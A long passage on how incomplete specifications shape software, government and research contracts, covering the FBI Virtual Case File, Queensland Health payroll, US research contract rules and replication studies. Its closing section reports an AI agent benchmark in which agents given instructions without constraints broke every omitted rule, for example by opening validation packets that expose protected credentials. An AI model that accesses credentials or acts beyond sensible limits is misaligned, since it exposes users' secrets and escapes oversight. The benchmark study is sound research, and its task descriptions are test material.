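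An intermediary needs authority as well as knowledge of both sides. Levina and Vaast found that some key managers in the client's home country used their own position and resources to reduce the differences in status. A junior intermediary may be able to translate a question but lack the power to get the client to answer it. On the contractor's side, Soederberg's *Boundary Spanners in Global Partnerships* describes the managers whom large Indian firms place in offices around the world to serve their main clients. These managers have to deal with differences of organisation, region, nation, language and profession all at once.

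Clients can try to depend less on such people by having their knowledge written down. Kotlarsky, Scarbrough and Oshri report that researchers disagree about how well this works. Some studies find that written knowledge helps groups coordinate, because everyone can consult it and the groups need each other less. Others find that differences between groups of experts persist and limit how much they can share through documents. The payment platform fits both views, since the consultants' specifications saved the bank's employees much of the writing, but the employees still had to do the explaining.

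Projects also lose unwritten knowledge when the people who hold it leave. The contractor on the customer-access systems replaced its coordinator in Germany almost every year, because the coordinators wanted to return to India, where their experience abroad could get them a better job. The bank then had to arrange passwords and access to various systems for each new coordinator.

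## Surveys and official inquiries into requirements failures

Six projects at one German bank cannot show how common their problems are elsewhere. In 2012 Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started NaPiRE, a family of surveys that asks practitioners in different countries about requirements engineering. The name is short for *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, which is also the title of the initiative's main international paper (2016). According to *Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems* (2016), the questionnaire has 35 questions about how an organisation handles requirements, what goes wrong and what respondents think the causes are.

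*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports that 74 organisations in Brazil each described up to five problems they considered critical. Of these organisations, 31 (42%) cited incomplete or hidden requirements, and the same number cited requirements that were too abstract. Communication problems ranked first and fourth.

These categories overlap. If no receptionist tells the clinic's programmer about the letter D, one person may call that a hidden requirement and another a communication failure. The answers also depend on who gives them. A developer whose project went badly may find it easier to blame the requirements than his own code, and the surveys provide no way to check his account against the documents.

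*A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems* (1988) points to one reason why developers miss requirements. Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large projects. They found that few developers knew much about the field their software was for, and that projects often depended on one or two exceptional designers who did. The German bank also relied on a few such people.

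### How often projects fail

*Why Did Your Project Fail?* covers ordinary failures that never reached the newspapers. It draws on usable questionnaires about 235 projects in the United States, Australia and Chile, and analyses the 70 that developers considered failures. In 73% of these, someone had fixed the delivery date without adequate information about the requirements. In 81%, the estimate of the work was poor. The two problems are connected, since nobody can estimate the work well without knowing what the program has to do.

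The 73% figure for failed projects would be more informative alongside the same figure for successful ones. If 73% of those had also started with poor requirements, the result would show no link between poor requirements and failure. The 70 failures among 235 projects also don't give a failure rate, because the researchers asked the first group of respondents to describe one success and one failure each.

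Of the failed projects, 21 were outsourced and 49 were in-house. When the delivery date was set, the outsourced projects had significantly better requirements, perhaps because a client who has to sign a contract takes more care in writing down what it wants. But poor change control was among their most frequent problems. That fits the theory that gaps cost more to fill when each change has to be negotiated, although 21 projects is a small sample.

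The best-known failure rates come from the Standish Group, a US research firm. In 1994 it reported that companies cancelled about 31% of their software projects and that another 53% were "challenged". For projects started in 2006, the figures were 19% and 46%. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold disputed the 1994 results. According to *Why Did Your Project Fail?*, they found the cost overruns inconsistent with other surveys. They also suspected that the results were biased towards failure, because Standish had asked IT executives for stories of failure.

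Another difficulty is Standish's definition of a challenged project, which is one that runs late, costs too much or does not fully meet the users' requirements. All four Norwegian firms that Simula hired delivered late, so all four projects would count as challenged, including the two that produced good, maintainable systems. If handling shared phones put the clinic's program 40 hours over its estimate, that project would count as challenged too, even if the clinic was pleased with the result.

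Other measures give very different failure rates. The software writer Robert Charette suggests that clients abandon 5% to 15% of projects as hopelessly inadequate shortly before or after delivery, while some studies put failure as high as 85%. This range reflects differences in what people count as failure more than how well they write specifications.

Even within one organisation, people may disagree about whether a project failed. *Why Did Your Project Fail?* describes project managers who insisted that a project had succeeded although it had produced none of its intended benefits. Developers on the same projects were much more willing to admit failure. The paper concludes that in some companies no manager could safely admit one.

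### Whether late fixes cost more

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), by Tim Menzies and colleagues, compared how long developers took to resolve issues in 171 commercial software projects. In the overwhelming majority of results, issues that had survived through several phases of the work did not take significantly longer to resolve than those dealt with promptly. This contradicts the long-held belief among software engineers that a mistake costs many times more to fix late in a project than early on. If that belief were true, clients should spend heavily on finding gaps before programming starts.

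That does not rule out a modest increase, but a manyfold increase should have been easy to see in so many projects. The sample was unusual, however, because all 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a development method created and promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers see the method mainly as a better way to monitor a project, but teams that monitor their work closely may also be better at limiting the effort that late fixes take.

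The study also measures developers' time, not the price a client pays. As in Tirole's model, a firm may charge much more for a late change than the work costs it. A late change can therefore be expensive for the client even if it takes the programmer no longer than an early one, and the 171 projects provide no evidence about that expense.

### The FBI's Virtual Case File

Official inquiries can show how a particular gap in a specification turns into a loss, because investigators read the contracts and change orders and question the people who signed them. Surveys and repair times don't show this. But governments order inquiries into disasters, so nobody can use them to estimate how often gaps cause harm. Investigators also have hindsight, and an omission that looks glaring in their report may have been one of hundreds of open questions at the time.

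In June 2001 the FBI hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to modernise the software its agents used for investigations. In the main program, an agent had to go through 12 screens to upload a document. The first plan was to give the old programs a web interface. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the FBI decided this was not enough and planned a new system, the Virtual Case File, to make case information available throughout the bureau.

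The main account of what followed is the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005). The FBI used a cost-plus contract with a performance-based fee for SAIC because it wanted to start quickly and did not have clear requirements. The contract required only SAIC's best effort and set no firm completion milestones or penalties for missing them.

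From January to June 2002, agents, analysts and contractors met to work out what the system should do. They dropped the idea of replacing five separate programs and designed a new way of handling cases from start to finish. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Virtual Case File* (2005), FBI officials believed by November 2002 that they had defined the requirements adequately. By then, the two sides had produced, or were about to agree on, a requirements document of about 800 pages.

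Although the FBI had a very long requirements document, the Inspector General lists poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements first among the reasons for the delays and extra costs. One project manager estimated that the scope of the whole modernisation programme, which included the Virtual Case File, had grown by about 80% since it began.

The document's length also did not ensure that it covered the right things. Engineers whom the FBI brought in to review the system in January 2004 found 37 basic design flaws. For example, a backup server stood directly below the server it was meant to replace, so a spilled can of soda could have disabled both. The reviewers thought the FBI had concentrated on what the system should do for its users and had given SAIC too little technical direction. An FBI agent can describe every step of an investigation without specifying technical details such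 as server placement.

The staff of the House Appropriations Committee also list a lack of acceptance criteria among the contract's weaknesses. The FBI had described its requirements at length but had not made them verifiable, in the contract-theory sense. Turnover among managers can only have made this worse, because newcomers could read the requirements but had not heard the agents explain them. Between November 2001 and the audit, 15 key IT managers worked on the programme, five of them as permanent or acting chief information officer.

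SAIC delivered the first version on schedule in December 2003. The FBI rejected it as not functional and said SAIC had to resolve 17 issues first. By early March 2004, the FBI staff working on those issues considered all 17 corrected. That same month, other FBI staff tried to take imaginary investigations from opening to closure and found 400 problems. They did not tell SAIC about the 400 problems because they did not want the contractor to think no others remained.

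In January 2005 an outside reviewer, the Aerospace Corporation, recommended discarding the first version and starting again with commercial software. SAIC wanted another US$56.5 million to finish it, but the FBI ended the project in March, having committed US$170 million against an original budget of US$119 million for this part of the programme. IEEE Spectrum (2005) put the cost of the unusable code at US$105 million. An FBI official had said in January that SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005).

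Near the end, SAIC built and tested a smaller trial system, for US$17 million, that let agents submit documents for approval electronically. People involved regarded SAIC's delivery as a complete success, which the House Appropriations Committee's staff attribute partly to sound requirements and suitable milestones. But in the same report, the staff give a pilot project's failure to meet users' needs as one reason for ending the Virtual Case File. If this was the same trial, as it seems to have been, SAIC met the specification without giving the agents what they needed, which illustrates Easterbrook's distinction between a specification and a requirement.

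The Inspector General mostly blames the FBI, for poor management and unclear requirements. The attacks of 2001 forced a change that nobody could have specified in advance, but the auditors argue that the FBI could have handled it more cheaply if it had known what its original project required.

The Inspector General and congressional staff disagreed about the contract. The Inspector General considered the cost-plus form unsuitable and recommended milestones, penalties and a freeze on critical requirements before any new contract. The staff thought the form suited software development and that the FBI had failed to supervise the work. Bajari and Tadelis's model supports the staff's view, since the project was complex and bound to change. But Bajari and Tadelis assume that a cost-plus client can judge the work it is paying for, and the FBI had too few engineers to do that.

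A project manager who compiled lessons for the FBI wanted all future IT contracts to have a fixed price. He added that such contracts would need much more fully defined requirements.

### The Queensland Health payroll system

From 2005, the Australian state of Queensland paid contractors by the hour to build shared finance and payroll systems for its departments, but got only one department's payroll running. It then looked for a single company to take responsibility for the whole programme. In December 2007 it signed a contract with IBM that set a price for each piece of work and a procedure for changes.

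The first job was a payroll system for Queensland Health, the state's public health service. According to *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report* (Chesterman, 2013), the supplier of the old system, LATTICE, was about to stop supporting it, so the state wanted a temporary replacement by July 2008. IBM and the state had only about a month to define what the replacement should do. They agreed to keep the requirements to a minimum, but neither side had the final say on what the minimum was.

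The pay rules were the hardest part. In Australia, many employees' pay depends on awards, which are legally binding rules on matters such as overtime and shift work. IBM proposed to start from the payroll it knew from the state's housing department. That department had only a few groups of pay rules and no staff rosters, while Queensland Health had about 221 groups and needed rosters for its hospitals. IBM later argued that, for the main software, "payroll is payroll". Chesterman rejected this, noting that the new system also relied on a second program to interpret the awards.

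A good way to learn the pay rules would have been to watch a payroll clerk work. An IBM manager agreed that a full scoping exercise would have included this, but said it would have taken an enormous amount of time. He assumed that Queensland Health already had the information. The state's representative responsible for passing on that information knew that IBM was relying on a particular document about the pay arrangements, and did not warn IBM against it. By comparison, the head of IT at another Queensland health organisation told the inquiry that defining the scope of its own successful system had taken three years.

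In January 2008 IBM produced a scope that listed several unresolved issues, including staff who held more than one job and the connection to the finance system. IBM warned that resolving them might change the work. The state accepted the scope the following month, with minor revisions.

By the time the system went into use, the parties had agreed to about 220 changes. The stated reason for many of them was that the scope had "missed" a requirement. The table shows the main payments that Chesterman describes.

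| Change | Reason | Paid to IBM (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Delay while the parties argued about the finance connection | 1.88 |
| 184 | Settlement of the scope and a new schedule | 9.00 |
| 202 | Postponement of the start from November 2009 to March 2010 | 1.85 |
| 204 and 206 | New pay agreements | 1.58 |
| 210 and 220 | New legislation | 1.80 |

Change 184, in June 2009, was supposed to end the uncertainty about scope, but at least six more changes followed. Change 184 alone cost more than the A$6.2 million originally contracted for the whole payroll system. The official who approved it believed it would guarantee a working payroll, but conceded to the inquiry that the document did not require one.

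The last two rows show how gaps can cost money indirectly. The state mostly knew about the new pay agreements and laws when it negotiated Change 184, but left them out because it expected the system to be running before they mattered. The system was late again, so the state had to pay A$3.4 million to adapt it before anyone was using it.

Testing exposed thousands of defects, and the parties argued about their causes. IBM had to correct a wrong payment if it came from a programming error, but the state might have to pay for the correction if the rule had never been in the scope. A document that traced each requirement through the design to a test could have settled these arguments, but the parties never agreed on one. IBM urged the state to accept its version, but the state was reluctant because it would also have been accepting an incomplete scope that both sides by then knew would not produce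 correct pay.

The parties relaxed the tests the system had to pass and left the defects unresolved. The state feared that LATTICE would fail and leave staff with no pay, so it put the new system into use in March 2010, despite a tester's warning that more major faults were likely. Many health workers received the wrong pay or none. These errors resulted both from the gaps in the scope, which had produced a bad system, and from the separate decision to use it.

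IBM's payments had risen to A$25.7 million, more than four times the original price, and the work had taken three times as long as planned. Once the payroll functioned, it needed about 1,000 employees to process the data. Chesterman cites an estimate that it would cost A$1.2 billion over the next eight years. Only part of that is a loss, since any payroll for a large health service costs money to run, but the full figure is often quoted as the cost of the failure.

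Chesterman blames both sides. He calls Queensland Health "passive, perhaps lazy" in identifying what it needed, and finds that the official responsible for communicating the requirements was negligent. Some of the state's staff thought the details hardly mattered, since IBM had promised a payroll system and would have to supply one that worked. Chesterman calls this belief folly, because IBM had stated the limits of what it was offering.

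IBM argued that only the customer can tell a software developer what correct pay is. Chesterman replies that IBM was more than a developer, because it had presented itself as experienced in such systems and shared responsibility for finding out the critical requirements. He concludes that IBM left the scope uncertain because it could charge for later changes, which suited its short-term commercial interests.

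This is the clearest case of opportunism in the evidence so far, but unlike the programmer who notices shared phones and says nothing, IBM told the state that the scope was incomplete and that changes might follow. The state was in a hurry and signed without settling the open issues.

The finding also rests on testimony from 60 witnesses, whom the commission examined over 36 days of hearings, according to the state premier's statement to parliament (Newman, 2013). Chesterman complains that many could not remember important events and that some were dishonest. His findings on the scope are better supported, because they draw on the contract documents and on admissions that officials made against their own interest. They also agree with a June 2010 audit in which, according to Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster*, the state's Auditor-General blamed poor definition of the scope and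 poor governance.

According to iTnews' *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry*, Chesterman also concluded that the state should never have given IBM the job. A better contractor might have insisted on a proper study of the pay rules, but it would still have needed Queensland Health to explain them.

### When the specification was right

Some expensive failures that look like gaps in a specification happen because the contractor did not follow it. In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft meant to study the planet's weather, because it approached Mars much too low. NASA's navigators had used figures from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, for the effect of small thruster firings on the spacecraft's path. The specification required these figures in newton-seconds, a metric unit, but Lockheed Martin's ground software produced them in pound-force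 seconds, so the navigators underestimated each effect by a factor of about 4.5.

The specification was complete on this point, since it stated the unit unambiguously and anyone could have checked whether the software used it. A test that compared the software's output with the specification could have saved the spacecraft, but more drafting would not have. NASA's investigation board criticised the checks on the ground software and the poor communication between the teams.

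The same kind of test would have helped Queensland Health much less. A payroll program could have followed its agreed scope exactly and still paid a nurse the wrong amount, because the scope left out the rule for her second job.

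## Contracts for research

Somebody at Queensland Health could have written down the rule for paying a nurse with two jobs, because the rule already existed. In research, the missing information may not exist yet. Suppose patients still miss appointments after the clinic installs its reminder program, so the clinic pays a university group to find out why. The clinic can state the question but cannot describe the answer, because it doesn't know it yet. It may be unable to describe the method either. The group could interview patients, analyse the appointment records or send different reminders to different people, and its findings in the first month may show that its plan for the second was wrong.

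Research is also hard to judge afterwards. If the reminder program sends no messages, the software firm has clearly failed. But if the researchers report no pattern in the missed appointments, either there is no pattern or they searched carelessly, and a court would struggle to tell which. A contract that pays only for finding the cause would leave careful but unlucky researchers unpaid, while a requirement to search carefully would be almost impossible to enforce.

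### The US rules on research contracts

For decades, Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers US government purchases of research and development, stated that most research contracts have objectives for which nobody can precisely describe the work or methods in advance. It also stated that it is hard to judge how much effort an approach will need or how likely it is to succeed.

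Officials still had to write a "clear and complete work statement". For basic research, it had to describe the area to explore, and for applied research and development, the end objective. It was supposed to leave the contractor free to be inventive about the rest. Officials also had to consider including background information, such as earlier results and anything that might constrain the work. The clinic, for example, should tell its researchers about the letter D, or they may count dead patients among those who missed appointments.

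The old text also warned officials not to mix the wording of two kinds of contract. A level-of-effort contract requires an agreed amount of work and a report on the results, while a completion contract requires a defined product. If the clinic ordered both 300 hours of analysis and "a model that predicts missed appointments", and the hours ran out without a working model, the two sides could disagree about whether the group had finished.

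The old text called cost-reimbursement contracts "usually appropriate" for research, because vague specifications and unreliable estimates normally rule out a fixed price. It allowed fixed prices for minor projects with well-defined objectives and for short early studies. Later contracts were supposed to move towards fixed prices as the design became firmer. Where possible, an agency was also supposed to avoid committing to a particular product until early studies had shown that it was probably feasible and the agency knew its own minimum requirements. This is close to Bajari and Tadelis's advice for complex projects, but it adds that a client can buy information first and write the specification afterwards.

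The *FAR Overhaul*, which began in 2025, removed most of this guidance. The new Part 35 no longer explains why research is hard to describe, and it has no section on work statements or the form of contract. Officials must now follow the general rules in Part 16, which allow cost-reimbursement only if an agency cannot define the requirements well enough for a fixed price or cannot estimate the costs accurately enough. Much research meets at least one of these conditions, so officials can still use cost-reimbursement, as the old text recommended, but they now have to make the case for it themselves.

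The Aerospace Industries Association's *Feedback on Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul* (2025) warned that the deletion could lead agencies to set fixed prices for research with imprecise specifications and inaccurate estimates. The association has an interest here, because its members would have to pay for the resulting overruns, but the old rules gave the same reasons for caution. It asked the government to put a warning in Part 16, but the current cost-reimbursement provisions there don't contain one. They also omit the older *Subpart 16.3*'s suggestion that a contract repaying costs without a fee may suit research, particularly at universities and other non-profit organisations.

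The government does not seem to want fixed prices for all research. The White House's April 2026 executive order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, names research as an appropriate use of cost-reimbursement, but its exemption for research does not remove the need to justify that choice in writing. Part 16 still requires officials to record their reasons for choosing a firm fixed price for research, except in small purchases under simplified procedures. They need not do this for ordinary purchases.

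The wording may change again. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that nearly all agencies have already adopted the overhauled text, but that the formal proposals for Parts 16 and 35 appeared only on 18 September 2026. The public can comment until 19 October.

### Paying for effort and choosing the researcher

The current rules allow several ways to pay for work that nobody can fully define. Suppose the clinic could use two of them and expects the university's costs to be $30,000. Under a fixed-price, level-of-effort contract, it might pay $33,000 for 300 hours of work and receive a report on whatever those hours produced. The clinic knows what it will spend, but bears the risk that the research will be unfinished.

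Under the completion form of a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the clinic would repay the group's costs and add a fixed fee of, say, $3,000. The group earns the full fee by delivering a final report that meets the goal. If the work costs $36,000 and the clinic agrees to continue, it pays $39,000. The fee stays the same, so the group makes no extra profit by spending more. In both cases the clinic bears most of the uncertainty, either as unfinished work or as a higher bill.

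When a client cannot specify the result, the choice of contractor matters more. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, agencies must ask bidders on research contracts to identify the technical uncertainties and propose ways to resolve them. Agencies should choose the bidder with the best ideas and expertise, and price is usually not the deciding factor. Officials also study each cost estimate to judge how well the bidder understands the project. An estimate of ten hours for the clinic's question would suggest that the researchers had not thought about how to reach patients who do not answer the phone.

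Agencies can go further and let researchers propose the work. In a broad agency announcement, an agency describes the areas that interest it, and scientific reviewers judge the proposals. They do not have to rank the proposals against each other, because the bidders are not responding to a common work statement. Unlike the German bank's contractor, which wrote a specification full of gaps, a research contractor often knows the subject better than its client, so it may write the better specification. The clinic would still have to explain what it could do with the findings.

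### Who should own the results

When the parties to a research contract cannot describe a discovery in advance, they can still agree on who will own it. In *The Management of Innovation* (1994), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole applied the theory of residual control rights to this choice of owner. In their model, a research unit works for a customer, and the chance of success depends on effort from both, which no contract can enforce.

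Suppose a small laboratory works on an invention that would be worth $10 million to a drug company. The chance of success is 40%, or 60% if the laboratory makes an extra effort that costs it $900,000. If the company owns the result, it can use the invention without paying the laboratory more. The laboratory therefore makes no extra effort, and the company can expect $4 million.

If the laboratory owns the result, the company has to buy the invention, and equal bargaining gives each side $5 million. The extra effort now raises the laboratory's expected income by $1 million, so it is worth making. Together, the two sides can expect $5.1 million after the cost of the effort, instead of $4 million. But the company's share is only $3 million, so it would rather keep ownership.

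The laboratory could make up the difference by paying the company at least $1 million at the start, which is less than the $2.1 million the laboratory expects to gain from ownership. But a small laboratory may not have the money. Offering the company a large enough share of the later payment would not work either, because the laboratory would keep too little to justify the extra effort. The company therefore keeps ownership if it can dictate the terms, even though the two sides together would earn more if the laboratory had it. The opposite mistake, in which the laboratory has ownership when the company should, is less likely because a company can usually afford to buy it.

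The company should own the invention instead if, for example, success depended mainly on its own tests and data. Aghion and Tirole also show that the parties may gain from dividing the rights by type of invention, so that each owns the uses its efforts contribute to most.

Josh Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai (2003), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, tested the prediction that a shortage of money affects a contract's terms, using 200 agreements between biotechnology firms and partners. When biotechnology firms could raise little from investors, their agreements were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner, and such agreements were significantly less successful. The parties were also especially likely to renegotiate them if the financial markets recovered, which suggests that the shortage of money had affected the terms, and not just that firms had worse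 projects to offer in bad years.

### The right to stop

Even with ownership rights, a client may not know whether the researchers are working on its project. A scientist can use one company's money to run an experiment that mainly helps another project, and an outsider would have trouble proving it. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2010) argues that when a contract cannot specify the research activities, the best arrangement gives the financing company an option to end the agreement and receive broad property rights if it does.

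As an invented example, suppose an honestly run project is worth $6 million to the company if it continues. If the company stops the project, it no longer has to share the profits, and the rights it takes over are worth $7 million. If stopping cost nothing, the company would end even a good project and keep the results. If stopping cost $2 million, for example through a payment to the researchers, the company would gain only $5 million by stopping, so it would let them carry on.

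Now suppose the researchers have diverted much of the money to a side project, so that continuing is worth only $3 million to the company. The rights it can take over may still be worth $7 million, because they are broad enough to include the side project. Stopping then gives the company $5 million after the payment, which is more than the $3 million from continuing. The researchers can foresee this, so they have a reason not to divert the money, and nobody has to prove to a court what each experiment was for.

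The contracts fit this theory. Lerner and Malmendier studied 584 biotechnology research agreements and found that the financing firm received termination rights together with broad intellectual property rights when the parties could not specify a lead product candidate, the particular product they hoped to develop. When the parties can name one, the contract can describe the work in more detail, and the firm has less need for the option to terminate.

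Early research is also riskier, and a company might want the right to end the agreement for that reason alone. Lerner and Malmendier therefore examined how the terms varied with the research firm's finances and abilities and with the type of financing firm. They conclude that the results favour their explanation over ones based on uncertainty or hidden information about quality. Even so, the agreements show only what the parties feared, not how often researchers misused the money.

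The clinic could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by reserving the right to end the study after three months for a set payment and to keep the interview notes and data. It would then not need to find out whether a research assistant had spent her time on its patients or on her thesis.

### What drug companies send out and what they keep

Some clients keep the research that is hardest to specify and outsource the rest. Pierre Azoulay (2004), in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries*, studied how pharmaceutical companies divide their clinical trials between their own staff and contract research organisations, which run trials for other firms.

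Azoulay distinguishes trials that mainly produce data from those that mainly produce knowledge. In a large trial of a well-understood drug, most of the work may consist of recruiting patients, following the protocol (the written plan) and filling in forms correctly. In a trial of a drug that works in a new way, somebody also has to notice unexpected reactions and think about what they mean. Using interviews and data on individual projects, Azoulay found that companies were more likely to outsource the data-intensive projects and keep the knowledge-intensive ones in-house.

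His explanation resembles Holmström and Milgrom's model of the teacher paid for test scores. A contract can pay an outside firm for each patient it enrols and each form it completes, but this gives the firm's staff less reason to spend an afternoon on a puzzling blood test. An employer can reward that work years later with a promotion, based on a manager's opinion that no court could check.

Companies might divide the work this way even if their own scientists and contractors had the same incentives. A company's scientists know the drug's history, including the experiments that failed, and are more likely to recognise a strange result. The pattern also doesn't show whether contractors would have done the most difficult trials well if companies had outsourced them.

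### How much a written protocol conveys

Even research that someone has already done successfully can be hard to specify. *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Timothy Errington and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. The project gave much of the laboratory work to commercial contract laboratories and university facilities that do experiments for others, so it resembled outsourcing more than most replications do.

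The researchers could not design a protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the published paper alone, so they had to ask the original authors for clarification every time. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, minimally helpful for 9%, and no help at all or unresponsive for 32%.

The papers also lacked data. To decide how many animals or samples to use in a repeat, a researcher has to know how large the original effect was and how much the measurements varied. These data were publicly accessible for only four experiments, and for 68% of the experiments the team could not get them even by asking.

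The project finished 50 experiments from 23 papers, about a quarter of the experiments it had planned. A written order for an experiment might not leave out as much as these papers did. Scientists write papers to convince other scientists of a result, often within a journal's word limit, and they may assume that readers know the usual techniques. The papers' authors also had no duty to answer questions about work they had finished years earlier. A client who is paying for an experiment has good reason to explain it fully and to answer the contractor's emails.

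The project's own protocols are closer to a specification. The researchers wrote them for other laboratories to follow, used whatever the original authors had told them, and had outside experts review them before the work began. Even so, 67% needed changes once the laboratories started, and the laboratories could make only 41% of those changes. A reviewer cannot tell from reading a protocol, for instance, that a tumour will grow too slowly to reach the required size in three weeks.

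When the laboratories did finish, they often found much weaker effects. Among effects originally reported as positive, the median was 85% smaller in the replications, according to a companion paper, *Investigating the Replicability of Preclinical Cancer Biology* (2021). An undocumented detail could explain some of these differences, but the original result could also have been a fluke or an exaggeration. Anyone who commissions research has the same difficulty telling these explanations apart when a contractor reports that a promising method did not work.

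### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Some of what a paper leaves out is tacit knowledge. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The design was fairly simple, and several papers described it.

Collins found that no laboratory built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with people who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or a scientist who moved between laboratories. Contact with an intermediary who had only read about the laser, or talked to somebody who had built one, was not enough.

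In later work, Collins showed how builders could pass on a detail without knowing that it mattered. One electrical lead in the laser had to be short, and some early builders made it short because they copied the layout of a working laser. A builder who worked from a circuit diagram could connect every part correctly and still get no beam, because the diagram does not show wire lengths. Those early builders could not have put the length in a specification, and a newcomer had no reason to ask about it.

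The laboratories were partly rivals, however, whereas a client normally wants its contractor to succeed and would volunteer what it knows. One scientist told Collins that his laboratory answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more, so some of what the papers left out may have been secret rather than tacit. But Collins also observed that scientists with a working laser sometimes had trouble building a second one, which rivalry cannot explain.

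Similarly, staff at some of the German bank's contractors needed repeated explanations even when they had detailed documents. For research, the practical remedy is for the client to let the contractor watch the method in use or to send someone who has used it. A client that has never used the method can do neither, and should look for a contractor who has used it.

### One question, 29 analyses

A client who outsources data analysis can send everyone exactly the same file and still leave the methods unspecified. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same data on football players and referees. They asked every team whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The analysts chose their own methods.

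The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios ranged from 0.89 (the odds of a red card were 11% lower for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (the odds were almost three times as high), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not.

The teams had made different but defensible choices. They used 21 combinations of additional facts about the players and matches, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained much of the variation, so a client could not have avoided it simply by hiring the best-qualified team. Like the four firms that built one system for Simula, the teams were competent but filled the same gaps differently.

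*Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, 2021) traces most of the disagreement to an imprecise question. A client might want to know whether players with dark skin receive more red cards for any reason, including the positions they play in, or whether referees treat two otherwise similar players differently. An analyst who takes account of position is answering the second question. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with a precisely defined question, reasonable methods gave results within a narrow range.

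If they are right, the 29 teams' results mostly show the effect of an ambiguous specification, not a limit on what a specification can do. The study also differs from a contract because its organisers deliberately left the choice of method open, to see how much it mattered. The teams had no client who needed to make a decision and could tell them which meaning was useful.

The clinic's question about missed appointments has the same weakness. If the clinic asks whether reminders work, one analyst may count a patient who cancels an hour beforehand as a success because she gave notice, while another may count her as a failure because nobody else could use the slot. The clinic could settle this in advance by explaining that it wants to fill its appointments. For choices it has not thought of, it could ask the group to run several reasonable analyses and report whether the answer changes.

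## AI agents given incomplete instructions

Repeating the red-card study with a more precise question would mean recruiting dozens of analysts again. With AI agents, researchers can delete a sentence from the instructions and rerun the task within minutes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AM-BENCH* with 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory, transcribing a recording or compiling a sales report.

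Each task has seven versions. One has full instructions, and each of the other six leaves out one kind of information or makes it ambiguous: the goal (what the agent should deliver), the context (for example, which data source or tool to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do or open). In one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the agent is asked for a "suitable summary" of the file, while the version with no goal names the file but doesn't include what to do with it.

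Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A program compared each run with the full instructions, even if the agent had not received them. An agent completed the task if it produced the right result through the required steps, and complied if it broke none of the constraints. It succeeded only if it did both. The table gives the average percentages.

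| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Agents given no goal succeeded in only one run in eight. This low rate is to be expected, because nobody could work out from a file name that the client wants its lines counted. The agents that did succeed presumably found clues in other parts of the tasks.

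Without clear context, agents knew what to produce but had to find the right data or work out how to submit the result. They used about 174,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, compared with 107,000 with full instructions. Huang and colleagues think agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare sources, much as METR's outside contractors had to search through code that the maintainers already knew. Each run stopped after five minutes, so an agent that would have found the right source in ten minutes counts as a failure.

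Results also varied considerably between attempts. One of the two DeepSeek models had the highest average success on the incomplete versions. It succeeded at least once in three attempts in 39.9% of cases, but in all three attempts in only 11.0%. A client who gets a good result from an agent on one vague request therefore can't count on getting it again.

OpenAI's two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success on tasks with full instructions and the lowest average success on the incomplete versions. The harness also affected success, but in no consistent direction. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the average success of one DeepSeek model by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. The researchers did not test the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which they used to polish their text.

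### Rules that nobody stated

Agents completed slightly more tasks when the constraints were left out of their instructions than when the instructions were complete. But no run succeeded, because every completed run broke an omitted constraint.

In one task, for example, the agent has to find three possible times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The full instructions forbid it to open "validation packets", and the description of the tool that fetches them warns that the packets expose protected credentials. The version without constraints omits both the ban and the warning, and adds an instruction to use any validation material that appears useful.

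An agent that then opens the packet is doing what the client suggested, and a careful human contractor might well do the same. The zero is therefore weak evidence of whether agents respect limits that any sensible worker would recognise. The worker who carried boxes could see the vase in her path, but in the meeting task the researchers had removed the label marking the packet as off limits.

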